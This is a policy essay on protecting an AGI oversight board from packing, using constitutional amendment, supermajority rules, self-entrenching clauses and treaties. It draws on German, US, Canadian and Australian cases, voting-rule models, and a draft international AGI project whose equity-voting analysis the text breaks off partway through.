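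The Court took no side. In a statement on the bill, Schneider reports that the Court did not object to the amendment and found the arguments for both positions easy to understand.

Böckenförde's argument is stronger, because the rules that did go into the constitution make the omission more dangerous. A hostile majority could lower the threshold for electing judges by statute and fill the Bundestag's seats on the court with its own candidates as they became vacant. Those judges would have twelve-year terms that a later majority could not shorten without amending the Basic Law. The Bundestag elects four of the eight judges on each panel, and four would be enough to protect the government's laws because a tied panel cannot declare a law unconstitutional. Stefan Martini, a public law researcher at Kiel University, warned DW more generally that a reforming government would also find entrenched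 rules harder to reverse.

For an oversight board, I would lock the vote to appoint and the fallback in the same constitutional text.

 Locking the vote alone would let a minority empty the board, and locking neither leaves both open to an ordinary majority.

### The failed election of July 2025

The first test came within seven months, on 11 July 2025, when the Bundestag was due to elect three judges. The governing CDU/CSU and SPD had agreed on the candidates, and the responsible committee had approved them that week. Then a large group of CDU/CSU members refused to support Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor nominated by the SPD, mainly because of her views on abortion. The CDU/CSU leadership also cited a late allegation of plagiarism, which she rejected. The Bundestag took all three elections off the agenda.

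Brosius-Gersdorf withdrew in August, and the SPD nominated Sigrid Emmenegger, a federal administrative judge, in her place. On 25 September the Bundestag elected Emmenegger and the two remaining original candidates, Ann-Katrin Kaufhold and Günter Spinner.

The holdover rule kept Josef Christ in office during the delay, after his term ended in November 2024 and until Spinner replaced him. The fallback was less important. The Court had proposed candidates for Christ's seat in the spring, so the Bundesrat could have filled it by September, but it left the choice to the Bundestag.

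This was a mild test, because the trouble started inside the governing coalition, not with a hostile minority, and the parties solved it by replacing one candidate. The coalition had the simple majority needed to lower the threshold but did not use it. However, two thirds is now hard to reach. The coalition and the Greens together have 413 seats, seven short of two thirds if every member votes, and the CDU/CSU has a policy against cooperating with the Left or the AfD. A longer deadlock would give the coalition a much stronger reason to lower the threshold.

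### The US Supreme Court

The US Constitution requires a Supreme Court but does not fix its size, which Congress sets by statute. Congress created six seats in 1789. In 1801, an outgoing majority voted to cut the Court to five at the next vacancy, which would have denied the incoming president, Thomas Jefferson, an appointment. His supporters repealed the cut before it took effect. Congress then raised the number to seven in 1807, nine in 1837 and ten in 1863. In 1866 it voted to shrink the Court to seven as seats fell vacant, which kept President Andrew Johnson from appointing anyone. It restored the number to nine in 1869, after he had left office.

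The number has stayed at nine ever since, without any constitutional protection. The most serious attempt to change it came in 1937, when President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for up to six more justices after the Court had struck down much of his economic programme. The Senate, where his party had a huge majority, sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20. So an ordinary statute can last a long time if enough legislators think changing it would be illegitimate. But a new AI board would have no such tradition to protect it, and the Court's own size changed repeatedly in its first 80 years.

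Several members of Congress have tried to write the number of Supreme Court justices into the Constitution. In 1954 the Senate voted 58 to 19 for an amendment that would have fixed the number at nine and made justices retire at 75, but the House did not pass it. Since 2020, Senator Ted Cruz and others have proposed amendments that would fix only the number, and neither chamber has passed one.

An amendment that only fixed the Supreme Court at nine seats would not have prevented two Senate decisions that affected who controlled the Court. In 2016 the Senate refused to consider Merrick Garland, President Barack Obama's nominee, and the Court had eight members for more than a year. In 2017 the Senate cut the votes needed to end debate on a Supreme Court nominee from 60 to a simple majority.

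### What an amendment for an AGI board would require

A constitutional amendment fixing the composition of a US oversight board would also need to create the board and give it the power to refuse training runs. Otherwise, Congress could abolish the board and set up another with different members. The amendment could also restore protection from dismissal at will, which no statute can now give the members because the Supreme Court based its decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on the Constitution.

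The difficult part is defining which models need the board's approval. A compute threshold written into the Constitution would soon be out of date. If Congress could set the threshold by statute, it could leave the board's seats unchanged but raise the threshold until no training run needed approval. Germany avoided this problem by listing its Constitutional Court's main powers in the Basic Law, but types of legal dispute change much more slowly than AI. Drafters could describe the covered systems in general terms and let the board set the technical threshold, though this would give the board more power.

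Under Article V of the U.S. Constitution, two thirds of each chamber of Congress can propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states, currently 38 of 50, must ratify it. Two thirds of the states can also ask Congress to call a convention to propose amendments, but they have never succeeded. The president cannot veto an amendment, so it is one of the few ways to create a board against a president's wishes. But proposing one through Congress takes the same two-thirds vote as overriding a veto, which the Democrats cannot reach alone, and any 13 states could then block the amendment by doing nothing.

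The states can ratify an amendment fairly quickly once Congress has proposed it. In 1971 they took about 100 days to ratify the one that lowered the voting age to 18. The amendment on congressional pay took more than 202 years, but every other ratified amendment took less than four. These figures leave out the years of campaigning before Congress acts and the many proposals that fail. Members of Congress have introduced more than 11,000 amendments. Congress has sent 33 to the states, which have ratified 27, the latest in 1992.

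The German amendment took less than three months from its introduction in the Bundestag to the Bundesrat's approval, and a little over a year from the state justice ministers' first call for reform. A country with a similar procedure could plausibly write protections for a board into its constitution before the board faced its first hard decision. In the United States, a board would almost certainly have to start work under a statute, with an amendment as a long-term aim at best.

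### Whether hard amendment rules reduce amendment

All of this assumes that a difficult amendment procedure prevents changes. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton questioned that in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015). Using data from the Comparative Constitutions Project, a database of national constitutions, they compared how often countries amended their constitutions with how difficult the procedure looked on paper. Researchers had built several indices of difficulty, which often gave conflicting results about which constitutions were hard to change.

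In one study's statistical models, the formal amendment procedure explained little of the difference in how often countries amend their constitutions. How often a country had amended its previous constitution was a better predictor. The study used this as a rough measure of "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes to whether amending a constitution is normal.

George Tsebelis found the opposite in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022). He built an index of how hard democracies' constitutions are to amend, based on the bodies that must consent and the majority each one needs. He argued that a hard procedure keeps amendments rare, but a country with an easy procedure may also amend its constitution rarely because few people want to change it. Amendment rates should therefore vary widely among countries with easy procedures and be consistently low among those with hard ones.

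A standard regression tests only for a difference in the average, so it can miss this pattern. Tsebelis used a model in which the variation could also change with difficulty, and he found that amendments were fewer and varied less in number where the procedure was harder.

Tsebelis's question is closer to what a drafter needs to know, which is whether a hard procedure will stop people who want a change. But both studies compare countries that chose their own procedures, and countries that dislike amendments may also have chosen hard procedures. The studies also count amendments of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with packing. Germany's parliament has amended the Basic Law more than 60 times since 1949, even though each amendment needs two thirds of both chambers. Both large parties usually supported these amendments, so they are little evidence of whether one party could have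 packed the Court against the other's wishes.

An oversight board's protection depends more on whether a single political camp can meet the amendment threshold alone. Hungary's constitution required a two-thirds vote of its single-chamber parliament to amend it. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz and its ally won that share of the seats in 2010 with about 53% of the vote, and the next year they enlarged the constitutional court from eleven judges to fifteen.

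## Requiring a supermajority or several chambers to agree to a change

A drafter who cannot amend the constitution can still require, in the board's statute, a two-thirds vote of the legislature to change the board's composition rules. How well this protects the rules depends on the country. Some constitutions require a larger majority for laws on certain subjects, as Hungary's does with its two-thirds laws. In the United States, a later Congress can repeal the clause by simple majority.

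### Why one Congress cannot bind the next

American courts hold that one legislature may not bind its successors. They took this principle from English law, where William Blackstone justified it by arguing that every Parliament has equal authority. So if two statutes conflict and cannot be reconciled, the later one is the law.

*Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) describes two cases in which a legislature tried to make something permanent. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), an Ohio statute had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County. The US Supreme Court held that each legislature has the same power over such matters as the one before it, so the state could move the seat. In *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), Congress had "perpetually dedicated" land in Washington to Rock Creek Park, and the Court interpreted the statute in a way that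 avoided deciding whether Congress could bind later Congresses.

The same reasoning would apply to a two-thirds clause in an oversight board's statute. A later Congress could add seats by simple majority without repealing or even mentioning the clause. A court would almost certainly apply the new law, because it would contradict the clause and be the more recent of the two.

### The dispute over the rule

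Posner and Vermeule think the courts are wrong about this and that legislatures should be free to bind their successors, within the constitution's other limits. They argue that binding can be useful. For example, a lender may charge a government less interest if a later government would need a supermajority to repudiate the debt.

Posner and Vermeule also find no basis in the Constitution for the ban on binding successors. Article I gives legislative powers to Congress, but doesn't divide them between one Congress and the next. It does list several limits that English lawyers already recognised, such as the ban on punishing people under laws passed after they acted. Because the ban on binding successors isn't listed, Posner and Vermeule infer that it lacks the same force. As for equal authority, they point out that a rule allowing every legislature to bind its successors also treats every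 legislature alike.

Posner and Vermeule defend locks by comparing them to sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date. A sunset clause prevents a later legislature from keeping a law by doing nothing, and a lock prevents it from ending a law by an ordinary vote. Sunset clauses are generally accepted as valid, and Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to allow them but not locks.

John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport made the main argument on the other side in 1995. In a passage quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), they argue that a measure stopping a later legislature from acting works exactly like a constitutional restriction. They conclude that Congress cannot add such a restriction by statute, because the Constitution can be changed only through the procedure in Article V. Michael Klarman, another critic, objects on democratic grounds that present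 majorities should rule themselves.

In 2003, John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied to Posner and Vermeule, defending the traditional rule. McGinnis and Rappaport also replied that year, objecting that a bare majority could impose a two-thirds requirement on its opponents. They argued that a rule should be this hard to repeal only if it was equally hard to pass.

The critics have the stronger argument about sunset clauses. A majority can pass an expired law again, but it can't change a locked one. Posner and Vermeule would answer that the critics assume what they need to prove, which is that a current majority is entitled to get its way by passing a law. But most people and the courts start from that assumption.

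The outcome matters less to a drafter than it might seem, because courts might not enforce a lock against a later legislature. Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether they should. If courts didn't, each new Congress would have to enforce the lock against itself.

A statute can also be hard to repeal in practice even if no formal rule protects it. Levinson and Sachs (2015) question whether it makes sense to forbid formal entrenchment while allowing this kind. Posner and Vermeule give the example of US military base closures, where Congress let an outside body choose the bases because members expected to give in to pressure from their own voters. A majority could still have repealed the arrangement, but doing so would have been politically damaging. An oversight board might gain similar protection if many companies, states and foreign governments came to rely on its decisions, though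 a new board would not have that protection in its first years.

### The Independent Payment Advisory Board

Congress tested how far it could protect a board by statute when it passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. The act created the Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB) to slow the growth of spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. The board was to have 15 members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate for six-year terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017). If Medicare spending per person was set to grow faster than a target, the board had to propose savings, and the health secretary had to carry them out unless Congress intervened.

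The act protected this arrangement in three ways:

- Congress could not consider any bill that changed the board's recommendations without saving at least as much. The Senate could waive this only with three fifths of its members, normally 60 votes.
- Overturning a ruling by the Senate's presiding officer on this point also took three fifths. Otherwise, a simple majority could have declared that the restriction did not apply.
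- The act offered a fast procedure for ending the automatic savings, but only for a resolution that used a prescribed title and text and that a member introduced in 2017, by 1 February.

The House Rules Committee read the act as also limiting the House's ability to repeal the provision entirely. An early repeal bill, in the House Ways and Means Committee's *Medicare Decisions Accountability Act of 2011* (2012), would have abolished the board but left in force the protected subsection containing the special procedures, presumably to avoid a procedural objection.

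In January 2013 the House stopped applying the restrictions to itself. It adopts its rules by simple majority on the first day of each new Congress, and this time it added a sentence stating that the subsection "shall not apply". It did the same in 2015 and 2017. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress treats such procedures as internal rules of each chamber even when they are in a statute, so either chamber can change its own without amending the law. The restrictions remained in force in the Senate.

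No president ever nominated anyone to the board. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to spending growth never exceeding the target, which left the board with nothing to do. Official projections in 2015 and 2016 put the first breach in 2017, but later projections moved it to 2021. If the target had been breached while the seats were empty, the health secretary would have made the proposals instead. A similar rule for an AGI board would give the government a reason to keep the seats empty.

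Opponents tried the fast procedure, but it failed. Members introduced three of the prescribed resolutions in time, and LegiScan's *US SJR17* (2017) shows that one, with 25 Republican sponsors, died in committee. Congress used ordinary bills instead. On 2 November 2017 the House passed a repeal bill by 307 votes to 111, after a resolution in the Congressional Record had waived all procedural objections to considering it. A repeal clause in a large budget act abolished the board when the act became law on 9 February 2018, as Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 1395kkk* records.

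This is only a partial test because the board was unpopular in both parties. A member told the House that the repeal bill had 270 cosponsors from both sides (Congressional Record (2017)). The Senate passed the budget act by 71 votes to 28, more than the 60 needed for a waiver, so the restriction was not tested against a smaller majority there. In the House, however, a simple majority easily removed the restriction three times.

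Most bills in the US Senate already need 60 votes to end debate, whatever the board's statute provides. This is probably better protection against packing the board than a two-thirds clause in the statute, but it has similar weaknesses. Some budget bills are exempt, and the requirement is only a Senate rule. Formally, ending debate on a change to the rules takes a two-thirds vote. In 2017 senators avoided this by voting 52 to 48 that the 60-vote requirement did not cover Supreme Court nominees, without changing the rule's text. Scholars disagree about whether an earlier Senate can bind a later one with a two-thirds requirement like this, though the 2017 majority did not need to settle that question. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) disputes the claim that academics overwhelmingly think it cannot, and lists a former Senate parliamentarian among those who think it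 can.

### Canada's Supreme Court

A rule in an ordinary Canadian statute turned out to be far harder to change than it looked. The Supreme Court Act reserves three of the Court's nine seats for Quebec. In October 2013 the federal government appointed Marc Nadon to one of them. The Act required a link with Quebec's bar or courts, but Nadon was a federal court judge at the time, not a practising Quebec lawyer or a Quebec judge (Snyder 2014, *Reference re Supreme Court Act*).

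A challenge to the appointment reached the Court on 7 October, the day Nadon took his oath, and he stepped back from the Court's work the next day. Two weeks later the government asked the Court whether a former Quebec lawyer could fill the seat. The government also put a clause in a budget bill declaring that the Act had always allowed this. If the clause was valid, Parliament could settle the dispute by an ordinary vote.

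The Court answered on 21 March 2014, by six judges to one. Its docket, *In the Matter of Section 53 of the Supreme Court Act*, records that former membership of the Quebec bar was not enough and that Nadon's appointment had been void from the start. On the budget bill, the majority relied on the constitution's amending procedure, which requires Parliament and all ten provinces to agree to any change in the Court's "composition". *Reference Re Supreme Court Act* (2014) holds that composition includes eligibility for the Quebec seats, so Parliament could not change eligibility alone, even by calling the clause "declaratory".

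The Court did allow a parallel clause for the other six seats. A month later, in a case about the Canadian Senate, it applied the same amending procedure to several proposals. According to Asper Centre's *2014 SCC 32*, term limits for senators need the consent of seven provinces that together have more than half the population, while abolishing the Senate needs the consent of all ten. A drafter can likewise require more consent for the changes that would do the most harm.

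In the Canadian case, the government did not touch the number of seats, so a lock on the number alone would not have covered the change. The drafter of an oversight board's rules should therefore define "composition" in the text rather than rely on judges to read it broadly. A majority can also present a new rule as a clarification of the old one. That failed in Canada because a court had the final word on what the old rule meant.

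But unanimous agreement among eleven governments is very hard to get. A board with that protection could probably never correct a bad design, and any one province could demand something unrelated in return for its consent.

### How high to set the threshold

*The Calculus of Consent* (James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, 1962) gives the standard account of how a group should choose the number of votes a decision needs. It compares two costs. The first is the harm a decision does to people who opposed it. This falls as the threshold rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because anyone can then block a decision that would hurt them. The second is the cost of reaching agreement. This rises with the threshold, steeply near unanimity, because each person whose vote is still needed can demand more in return for agreeing. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

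There are two reasons to set a high threshold for changing the board's size and selection rules. The side that loses a dispute over packing the board loses every later vote, and legislators should seldom need to change the rules, so slow bargaining does little harm. Decisions to approve training runs and appoint members come up much more often, which is a reason to set lower thresholds for them.

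To illustrate the comparison with made-up numbers, suppose that raising the threshold from 60% to two thirds cuts the chance of packing over a decade from 8% to 3%, but raises the chance that a minority blocks a needed repair from 10% to 20%. The higher threshold is then better only if packing would do more than twice as much harm as a blocked repair. Nobody has good estimates of these chances for an AGI board. Still, if people in a drafting dispute write down their own estimates, they have to explain whether they disagree about the risk of packing or about how often the board will need repair.

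Buchanan and Tullock leave open whether the people living under a threshold would keep it. Barbera and Jackson (2000) study this question in *Choosing How to Choose*, and call a voting rule self-stable if no other rule could defeat it in a vote held under the current rule. In their model, members choose a rule before they know which proposals will come up. Each member knows only how likely they are to favour change, and wants the rule that will most often produce the result they prefer.

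In one of their examples, six of the ten members are each 99% likely to favour any change and the other four are each 1% likely to. The six do best when a change needs four votes to pass. If only three members support a proposal, each of the six is slightly less than 50% likely to be one of them. If four support it, the chance is nearly two thirds, so each of the six would want the proposal to pass. By similar reasoning, the other four do best with a threshold of eight votes.

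| Votes needed | Who wants a different rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The cautious four want more, and have 4 votes | The rule changes |
| 5 or 6 | The other six want 4, and have 6 votes | The rule changes |
| 7 | The six want fewer and the four want 8, but neither group has 7 votes | The rule stays |
| 8 | The six want fewer, but have only 6 votes | The rule stays |

All ten members would abandon any threshold below four or above eight. Of the thresholds in between, only seven and eight are self-stable, which rules out a simple majority of six. In another example, with five members, no threshold is self-stable. Three members want a threshold of two votes, one wants three and one wants four. Under a threshold of two, the two more cautious members have enough votes to raise it to three. The other three then have enough votes to lower it back to two.

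Barbera and Jackson's remedy is a separate, usually higher threshold for changing the rules. They prove that requiring a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing that rule is stable in every group. The familiar combination of a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two thirds for rule changes is not always stable. In a group of 16 where 11 members nearly always favour change and 5 almost never do, the 11 have just over two thirds of the votes and would use them to make change easier still. A three-quarters threshold, or 12 votes, would stop them.

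The model treats members as equal and their views as independent, but parties in a legislature vote together. Party discipline makes the problem worse in practice, because one election can give a single party enough votes to meet the threshold. A drafter should therefore set the threshold above the largest share of seats that one party or stable alliance has won in recent decades. If that would require nearly every vote, requiring a second body to agree as well is usually better.

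### When a second chamber helps

A second chamber protects the board to the extent that the same faction is unlikely to control both. As an illustration, a faction might have a 10% chance of winning two thirds of each chamber at any election. If the results in the two chambers are independent, its chance of winning two thirds of both is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If it always wins two thirds of both or of neither, the chance is still 10% and the second chamber adds no protection.

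Real chambers fall in between. If p is the chance in each chamber and r is the correlation between the two results, the chance in both is p² + r × p × (1 − p). The last column below assumes each election is independent of the one before.

| Correlation between chambers | Chance of two thirds in both at one election | Chance of this happening at least once in ten elections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | about 10% |
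| 0.5 | 5.5% | about 43% |
| 1 (always together) | 10% | about 65% |

The last column matters most because a hostile faction needs to win only once to break the lock. If the same faction tends to win all the chambers at the same time, even a result that is fairly unlikely at any one election becomes likely over several decades.

Chambers are likely to change hands together if the same voters elect them on the same day under similar rules. In the United States, both chambers changed hands in November 2006 and again in November 2026, even though only about a third of senators were up for election. Neither election gave a party two thirds of either chamber, so a two-thirds requirement would have given more protection than the second chamber. Germany's Bundesrat is more independent of the Bundestag because its members represent state governments that voters elect at different times.

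If a country has only one chamber, a drafter can require that chamber to pass the change twice with an election in between, as Sweden does for constitutional amendments. Voters can then remove the majority before the second vote, but a party that wins two thirds once has a better than average chance of doing so again.

Each additional chamber also makes honest repairs harder to pass. If two independent chambers each have an 80% chance of approving a needed repair, both would approve it only 64% of the time. The extra chamber is worth this drawback if it is likely to disagree with the first about packing the board in particular, rather than about everything.

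### The two-step attack

A supermajority requirement often has a gap that lets a simple majority get around it. Suppose a statute fixes the board at nine seats and requires two thirds of the legislature to change that number, in a country whose courts enforce such requirements. If the two-thirds requirement covers only the number of seats, a simple majority can legally repeal the requirement and then add four seats by an ordinary vote.

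In 2000, California's voters weakened a supermajority rule, although their aim was not to pack a board. State law required two thirds of voters to approve certain bonds and taxes for schools, but a simple majority could change that requirement. Barbera and Jackson report that Proposition 39, which lowered the threshold to 55%, passed with 53.4% of the vote, so it would have failed under its own threshold.

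In Barbera and Jackson's model, this kind of attack is worth attempting only if changing the rule takes fewer votes than winning the decision itself. If both take the same number of votes, a group that can change the rule can already win the decision, so it gains nothing from changing the rule first.

A simple majority could repeal a two-thirds requirement and then change the number of seats. Posner and Vermeule's solution is a clause that requires two thirds to agree to any change in the number of seats or in the clause itself. Repealing the clause then takes as many votes as changing the number of seats. A separate clause protecting the two-thirds requirement wouldn't work, because a majority could repeal that clause first, and the same is true of any further clause added to protect it.

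Such a clause stopped the parliament of New South Wales, an Australian state, from abolishing its upper house without a referendum. In 1929 the parliament passed a law requiring a referendum to abolish the upper house or to repeal the requirement itself. After a change of government, both houses passed one bill to repeal the requirement and another to abolish the upper house, without a referendum on either. Members of the upper house sued, and in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932), the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal, upheld an order blocking the bills.

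The clause worked because a British statute that ranked above state law required the parliament to follow its own rules about how to pass such laws. Only the Constitution ranks above the US Congress in this way. Posner and Vermeule cite law professor David Strauss's suggestion that if a legal system doesn't allow one legislature to bind another, a clause that protects itself will not change that. A US federal drafter can therefore bind later Congresses to such a clause only through a constitutional amendment. A company can protect a supermajority rule in its charter. Under Delaware's corporation law, if a charter requires more votes than the law does for some action, shareholders can remove that requirement only by the same larger vote.

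Even a clause that covers itself leaves ways around it. Posner and Vermeule illustrate this with a law that bans bicycles from a park and needs two thirds to repeal. A simple majority could order the police to ignore cyclists, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". The equivalents for an oversight board would be to forbid officials from enforcing its refusals, or to create a new "AI deployment council" with the same powers and different members. Posner and Vermeule reply that courts deal with evasion of this kind all the time, in tax law for example. But a court can do this more confidently if the text tells it to look at a law's effect. A clause for a constitution or another higher law could read:

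> Only a law approved by two thirds of all members of each chamber may change (a) any rule on the board's composition, including eligibility and quorum; (b) the board's power to refuse approval, or the steps that need its approval; or (c) this section. A law that would have the same effect needs the same vote, whatever its title or form. The constitutional court decides whether a law falls under this section.

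The words "of all members" matter because attendance can be low. In a chamber of 100 with a quorum of 51, two thirds of those present could be as few as 34 members. The last sentence has a court decide whether the two-thirds requirement applies to a bill, because otherwise the legislature's own majority would decide. The US Senate had that power in 2017, and 52 senators used it to set aside a supermajority requirement.

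## Anchoring the rules in a treaty

A legislature that cannot bind its successors can still make a promise to other countries through a treaty. Suppose the United States, Britain and Japan sign a treaty that fixes an oversight board at nine seats and names the appointing authority for each. The US government could not then lawfully change either rule alone. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that agree to it, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

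If a country breaks the promise, the other states can also protest, demand compensation or stop meeting their own obligations under the treaty. This could matter a lot in AI, because the United States depends on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea for essential parts of the semiconductor supply chain.

How well a treaty protects these rules depends on how much the other states want an independent board. A state that fears an accident in someone else's AGI project has good reason to object to packing the board, but a state that shares the project's profits, or is in the same hurry, may well agree to it. The treaty should therefore include at least some parties that would be worse off under a more permissive board.

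A treaty can protect a national board, or it can create an international one. A hostile majority would attack the two in different ways.

### A later statute prevails in US courts

For a national board, the main danger is that the legislature ignores the treaty. In US law, a treaty and a federal statute have equal rank. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888) that when the two conflict, "the one last in date will control the other". If Congress later passed a law giving the board thirteen seats, American courts would apply that law, even if the treaty set the number at nine.

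The United States would then be in breach of the treaty, but an American court would not act on the breach. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, judges have consistently left it to Congress and the president to decide whether the country has broken a treaty.

A treaty is harder to create than to override, because the US Senate must approve it by two thirds of the senators present, while Congress can override it with an ordinary statute. Many treaties also have no direct effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, and Congress can repeal that law.

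A treaty does offer one small advantage over a two-thirds clause in a statute, which is that Congress would have to pack the board openly. Since 1804, the courts have tried to interpret statutes so that they don't violate international law. If a bill let the president appoint "additional members as needed", a court could read it as applying only within the treaty's limit. A bill that says "thirteen members" would leave no room for that reading.

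*The Dubious Constitutional Origins of Treaty Overrides* (2022) criticises the later-statute rule because it conflicts with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international agreement on how treaties work. The United States never joined the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. The Supreme Court has repeatedly endorsed the rule, as the article acknowledges, so a drafter should assume it will stay.

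In France, a treaty ranks above statutes as long as the other parties also apply it, and French courts set aside even a later statute that conflicts with the treaty. A treaty would therefore protect a French board much better than an American one.

Congress cannot add seats to an international board, because the board belongs to several countries. At most, Congress can stop the United States from cooperating with it, or the government can withdraw.

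### Leaving the treaty

A government can often lawfully leave a treaty, and once it has left, it no longer has to follow the treaty's rules on the board. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows a state to withdraw only if the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations in a single memorandum. *Sixty-Six at Once* (Jain, 2026) shows how much their exit rules differed. The UN climate convention requires a year's notice and forbids withdrawal in a member's first three years. The International Labour Organization, which was not among the 66, requires two years' notice. The Global Counterterrorism Forum was created by a joint ministerial statement rather than a treaty, so it had no exit rule. If governments set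 up an AGI board the same way, any of them could leave without notice.

A notice period for withdrawal helps because the treaty stays in force until the period ends. A government that wanted approval for one training run would have to wait a year or two to be free of the board, or break the treaty. Withdrawal also doesn't cancel earlier obligations, such as unpaid contributions, but Jain points out that international law has almost no means of collecting these from a state as powerful as the United States.

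The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), for example, has no withdrawal clause. When the US Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country first met its financial obligations. Health Policy Watch reports that the WHO accepted this condition. The United States gave the year's notice and left in January 2026, but Fortune (2026) reports that it had not paid what it owed.

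Jain cites Laurence Helfer, a scholar of treaty exit, who suggests that treaties should impose graduated penalties for leaving, such as fines or a gradual loss of privileges. For an AGI treaty, losing access to chips or jointly owned models would probably deter a government more than a fine it could refuse to pay. The other members can cut off this access themselves, without going to court. However, the harsher the penalties for leaving, the fewer governments will join.

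### The law against leaving NATO

In 2023 the US Congress tried to protect the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, by passing a law that forbids the president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from it without the approval of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes the law as apparently the first to prohibit a president from unilaterally withdrawing from a treaty.

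The U.S. Constitution explains how the country enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. Presidents and Congress usually shared the decision to leave in the 19th century, but presidents increasingly made it alone in the 20th. In 2020 the Justice Department claimed that the power to withdraw belongs exclusively to the president and that Congress cannot restrict it.

The department made this claim about the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed observation flights over members' territory. Congress had required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal. Trump announced the withdrawal without giving that notice, and Congress took no formal action in response.

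Some supporters of presidential power compare leaving a treaty with dismissing an official. The Senate approves both treaties and appointments, but the president can dismiss many officials without its consent. The Supreme Court widened the dismissal power in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, which probably makes the comparison more persuasive to the executive branch.

A court might refuse to hear a challenge to a withdrawal. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), members of Congress sued over the end of a defence treaty with Taiwan, and the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. Four justices thought the question was political. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case came too early because Congress had taken no formal position. He wrote that if Congress did take one, the Court would have to decide the question.

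According to Lawfare, the 2023 law was drafted to put Congress in the strongest possible position to sue. A 2012 Supreme Court decision about passports also helps Congress, because it held that courts should decide whether a statute unlawfully limits the president's power over foreign affairs.

The harder problem is who could sue. A plaintiff must show a specific injury of their own, and individual members of Congress usually fail this test when the injury is to Congress as a whole. An early version of the NATO law included a process for authorising a suit on behalf of either chamber. Such a suit would have been more likely to pass the test, but the final version left the process out. A law protecting an AGI treaty should include it.

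A court might also rule too late to stop a withdrawal. Under international law, a head of state can generally withdraw a country from a treaty by following the treaty's own procedure, which for NATO means giving a year's notice. The dispute in *Trump v. Slaughter* took 15 months to resolve. If a challenge to a NATO withdrawal took as long, the United States would be out before the final ruling, and the other members might treat the exit as valid whatever an American court decided. An AGI treaty could reduce this risk by making a withdrawal notice valid only if it came with proof of the legislature's approval. The other members could then reject an unauthorised notice without waiting for a court.

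Nobody has tested the NATO law. Trump said in April 2026 that he was considering leaving, and The Indian Express' *Trump called NATO a ‘paper tiger’, then signed Greenland pact* (2026) reproduces a post quoting him as saying, "I don't need Congress for that decision." As far as public reporting shows, he had not given notice by late November, when NATO's *Joint statement* (2026) described an "outstanding meeting" between him and Secretary General Mark Rutte. The law may have discouraged him, but many other things may have done so too.

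Some members of Congress evidently think the law is too weak. *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026) reports on a bipartisan bill from September that would require the president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal. Any withdrawal would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill faces the same objection as the existing law, since a president who claims exclusive power would say that Congress cannot impose this limit either.

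Even if the courts upheld the NATO law, it would restrain only a president acting without Congress. A president whose party controlled both chambers could get permission to withdraw through an ordinary act of Congress. The law also doesn't require a president to take part in the alliance. The January memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities", as far as the law permits. A government could likewise stay in an AGI treaty but withhold money, information or its nominees for the board.

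### MacAskill's draft treaty

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a treaty for an international AGI project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note published by the research organisation Forethought. He models the project on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network and later renegotiated its founding agreements.

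The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would give up training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work, and a board of governors would represent every country with more than 1% of the investment. The governors would act as an oversight board because they would decide when to deploy a model, but they would also run the project they oversee.

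MacAskill wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. He expects a coalition to be safer than one democracy, because each member will fear being overpowered by the others and will demand checks. He concedes that more members could make the project slower, more bureaucratic and harder to keep secure.

He has to persuade the United States to join as well. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the plan gives other countries real influence over a fairly small number of decisions and lets the United States decide the rest. Countries vote in proportion to their equity, meaning their ownership share in the project:

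| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it hasn't attacked a member or trained large models without the project's permission. Companies and individuals can share in the profits but cannot vote.

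Votes on the board of governors depend on equity, so adding seats would not change who controls it. To pack the board, a member would have to change the equity shares or how the board counts them.

Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has on its own if all equity votes. The note gives two different rules for major decisions. The main text requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes, and it lists amendments to the treaty among the major decisions.

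### Who can amend the draft

Suppose first that other countries buy the whole 23%, so that all equity votes. An amendment needs 66.7% of the vote. The United States has 52%, so it can block any amendment but cannot pass one alone. All nine founders together have 67%, which is just enough to pass one.

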